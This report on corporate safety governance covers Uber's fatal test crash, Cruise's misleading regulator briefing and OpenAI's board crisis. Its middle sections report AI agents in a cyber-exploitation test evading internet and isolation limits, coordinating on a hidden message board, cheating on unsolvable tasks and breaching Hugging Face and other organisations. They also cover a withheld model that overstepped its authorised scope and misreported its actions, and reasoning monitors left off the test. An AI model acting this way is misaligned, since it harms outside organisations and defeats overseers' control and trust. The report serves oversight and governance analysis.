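The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's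 own emergency braking while Uber's computer was driving, so Herzberg's safety depended on the operator's attention.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. In late 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The ban on phones was clear and easy to check because a camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. A change like halving the crew should have reopened the car's approval, but Uber had no such approval in place.

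The Information reported that Robbie Miller, a manager who worked on the testing programme, emailed executives five days before the crash to complain about careless operators and frequent accidents. He wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. The executives could have stopped the tests that afternoon, but did so only after Herzberg died. Testing resumed nine months later with two people in each car and Volvo's automatic braking switched on. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

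### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software wrongly registered a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash honestly. Federal rules required it to describe serious crashes to the national road safety regulator, and its California permits depended on the state's trust. In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel published a report on its investigation for Cruise and General Motors. It found that before the company met officials the day after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees, including senior leaders, knew the car had dragged a pedestrian.

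At those meetings Cruise's staff played a video and planned to rely on it rather than describe what happened. A bad internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed their car for the original collision. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that they intended to deceive anyone, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise was paying the firm, so its conclusion deserves some caution. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine.

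California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Two days later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business.

Bad news spread quickly inside Cruise, unlike at Boeing, but the company did not state it when briefing regulators. A leader can guard against this by requiring every briefing to a regulator to open with a written sentence stating the worst thing that happened to the victim, such as "Our car dragged her 20 feet."

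### OpenAI's board in November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, it found that it needed the consent of the company's staff, whereas California could order Cruise's cars off the road without its staff's consent.

OpenAI's board had some evidence that the company was not following its own safety procedure. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new releases. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025) that Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors in 2022 that the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. Microsoft also tested an unreleased feature in India without approval, and a director learned of the test from an employee rather than from Altman.

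When OpenAI's board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no example. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and the letter helped to bring Altman back. Many of those who signed expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

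The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that they had acted because they had lost trust in him, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said publicly that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which makes it hard to separate the loss of trust from concerns about safety.

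The directors never tried to block a model, so the episode does not prove that no board can restrain an AI company, though it is often cited as proof. Staff who would not accept losing their chief executive over a three-month delay might still accept the delay itself. The directors also weakened their position by leaving out the one argument that outsiders could have checked. If Hagey's account is right, they could have told staff that Microsoft had tested a feature in India without the approval that OpenAI's rules required.

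### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant the agents to stay off the internet and work separately, but they got round both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

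OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report show what staff knew at each point. The detail about 17 July comes from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board. |
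| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the test and the message board. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared software store. | OpenAI took the store offline and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in. | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
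| 19 July | Another security alert led to the same test. | Staff began stopping the test that afternoon, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. |

The people on call on 27 June had found the message board and could evidently have recommended a halt. They judged that the test could continue, and it ran for most of the next three weeks. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the early warnings "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have".

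On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and staff began to stop the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The company had deliberately removed some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking, but a much weaker reason to leave out monitoring,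 which does not restrict the models.

A leader without technical training could also have asked what the agents would do if a task was impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and some joined the attack on Hugging Face after recognising that it was probably unauthorised.

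OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must hear about such behaviour, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop. The rule's value will depend on which alerts count as severe. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This is useful, but the delay in June came before anyone had decided to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job that uses AI agents must now also have an approved safety case.

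Outsiders have confirmed much of what the agents did but much less of what the staff did. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which left out the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. Fortune (2026) reported questions about these limits and about why the investigators had only six days on site. METR says OpenAI first planned for two days and twice invited the investigators back with more data. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

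METR's investigators also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next accident. They say this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right to enter would not have this worry, because it would not need an invitation.

### Other systems that agents entered

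OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection, but it was slower to report that its agents had accessed Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It learned of this in August and reported it in September. An organisation cannot look for damage from an intrusion it does not know about, so the requirement to report needs a deadline as much as the requirement to stop does. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

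Anthropic had similar failures. Its Claude models breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one breach, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The company disclosed these cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic later disclosed another, and Infosecurity Magazine puts the total at four.

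The word "misconfigured" suggests a more ordinary failure than OpenAI's. The test was supposed to have no internet access, and somebody set it up wrongly. Someone other than the person who configured the test could check for this beforehand by trying to open a web page from inside it. Much less is public about who knew what, and when, at Anthropic than at OpenAI, so OpenAI's longer list of known missed warnings doesn't show that it missed more of them.

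### The dispute about OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's safety framework depends on people who test models for catastrophic risks and design protections against them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which did this work, at the end of July. That was within weeks of the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI denies a *Financial Times* report that it disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added the company's response a day later. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial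 Times* had not withdrawn its story when Constantin added the response.

Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks, but they disagree about whether that still amounts to a team. Constantin argued that nobody now has an overview of all the risks, but she wrote this before OpenAI named Jain, who may well have one. Specialists inside the cybersecurity team may also understand the models better than a separate group would.

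Without settling what counts as a team, a director can ask who now signs each risk assessment, whether that person's manager is also responsible for launching the product, and who would notice a danger that falls between biology and hacking. If the answers were better before the reorganisation, the requirement has become weaker even though its wording is the same.

### Training paused and a model held back

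OpenAI says the training pause after the breach, during which it moved staff to security and safety work, caused significant cost and delay. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

The second pause is a good example of a stop rule working. The company stopped even though hardly any harm had been reported and it was under heavy commercial pressure. Before resuming, it fixed the flaws its AI agents had found while trying to break out.

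The restart is harder to judge because OpenAI both set the condition for resuming and decided that it had been met. Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI announced this on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A leader who wants a pause to be effective should decide at the start who will confirm that it can end.

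On 28 September OpenAI also confirmed that it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The engineers faced a trade-off, because a more persistent model is less annoying to use but may do things nobody allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models, so customers would have found it better in that respect.

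Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that researchers voiced concerns and the company delayed the release. This is the clearest success among the cases at OpenAI. Earlier, in April 2025, the company had released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, although some testers felt that something was off.

OpenAI's public explanation leaves out who made the decision. Jain or Altman may have made it, or the board's Safety and Security Committee may have insisted on it. OpenAI also has not disclosed the score the model needed, the score it got, or whether anyone wrote down the required score before the test.

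These details affect how likely the success is to be repeated. If the model failed a written limit, the next model will face the same limit. If executives were instead responding to a worrying result two months after a scandal and a day before they were due at the White House, they might decide differently in a quieter month. The decision was good either way, but outsiders cannot yet tell which explanation is correct.

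### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if it could not keep its models safe as they became more capable. Many people who worried about AI considered this the strongest promise any developer had made, because it did not depend on what competitors did.

Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would help nobody if rivals carried on. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their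 ability to do useful safety research. It also said that the science of testing models was less clear-cut than it had hoped, and that no single company could meet some of the highest security requirements alone.

The argument about competitors is serious. Suppose three companies are equally advanced, and one pauses for a year while the other two win over its customers and staff. The dangerous model is still built at about the same time, by people who care less about safety. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. The pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold when it was hard to keep, and a company is most likely to need it in a close race. No developer would pause in a close race if each were willing to pause only with a comfortable lead.

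Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he understood the change but that it worried him. Without fixed thresholds, he said, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. NASA's engineers similarly came to accept damage to the space shuttle's O-rings little by little.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has given itself a way to relax its safety requirements. In April 2025 it added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust them if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are better than none, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

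Anthropic's engineers could not waive the pledge. The policy gave the company's board the power to change it, and the change was public and in writing. The pledge therefore met this report's definition of a non-negotiable requirement, but the company still dropped it when its leaders no longer agreed with it. A requirement like this binds the people below the authority that set it. To bind that authority too, someone outside it must share the power to change the requirement, such as a regulator, a court or a trustee whose consent the board needs. California's SB 53 is a small step in that direction. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change.

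Anthropic has replaced the pledge with published safety goals that have target dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the original wording of each goal that the company has completed or substantially changed, so readers can check whether it has quietly made a goal easier. In February, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its protections against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everything that outside participants in its reward scheme could find. The target date was January 2027, and Anthropic reported success in October 2026. But missing a goal only makes a company late, which is less serious than breaking a pledge to pause.

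On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

That supports Anthropic's claim that it will act cautiously without a rule forcing it to. But the step is narrower than the one Anthropic promised in 2023, which covered training as well as release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that safe AI is possible, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That threshold depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so outsiders could not check whether it had been met.

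Amodei now wants legislation to do what the pledge could not. It would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. This is consistent with the reasons Anthropic gave in February, since a law would bind its competitors too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a more detailed policy on the pace of development by that date. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing even when it hurts the company. He also argues that its attempt to lead by example encourages others to race, and he considers the example itself "woefully inadequate".

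*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause. Executives often assume that investors will punish a company for delaying a product, and this is weak evidence against that assumption, since it covers only one day's trading and investors may have been pleased by something else. Still, a director can cite it when a colleague insists that investors would never accept a delay.

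### Patterns across the cases

The table compares the first warning known to the public with the event that stopped the work.

| Case | First known warning | What stopped the work | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | A manager's email, 13 March 2018 | A death, 18 March | 5 days |
| Cruise | Staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, 3 October 2023 | California suspended the permits, 24 October | 3 weeks |
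| Hugging Face breach | A team at OpenAI saw the message board, late May 2026 | A second security alert traced to the test, 19 July | Nearly 8 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns, date not public | OpenAI's own decision, announced on 28 September 2026 | Not public |

In the first three cases, people inside the company had the important facts while there was still time to prevent some of the harm. Work would stop only if somebody with authority treated those facts as a reason to stop, and no written rule obliged anyone to, so it continued by default. A leader can easily change this. In January 2018, Uber could have decided to suspend testing if more than three cars were damaged in a month, and nobody would have needed to understand the software to apply that rule.

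Systems under test also had fewer protections than finished products. Uber's car lacked the emergency braking that any Volvo customer would have had, and OpenAI's agents ran without the monitoring that covered most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. Engineers have sensible reasons for testing a system without its usual protections, but these tests can harm people and organizations that aren't taking part, as they did Elaine Herzberg and Hugging Face. A leader's requirements should therefore apply from the start of testing.

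A handful of cases cannot show how often requirements fail. The public record might look much the same if developers' requirements held 99 times out of 100. These failures became public because somebody died, because a regulator acted, or because the victim noticed, as when Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Failures without an outside victim may never become public, and most successes may not either, since a team that delays a launch by a month to meet a requirement rarely makes the news.

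Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Letting the test continue on June 27, 2026 was an understandable mistake if OpenAI's on-call staff had handled 500 alerts that month and all the others were harmless, but a serious one if they had handled only five. OpenAI has not said how many they handled.

Developers could settle some of this by publishing a few numbers each quarter that wouldn't help a competitor build a better model: how many severe alerts they had, how many led to a pause within 30 minutes, how many releases they delayed over a safety requirement, and how many times somebody with authority waived such a requirement.
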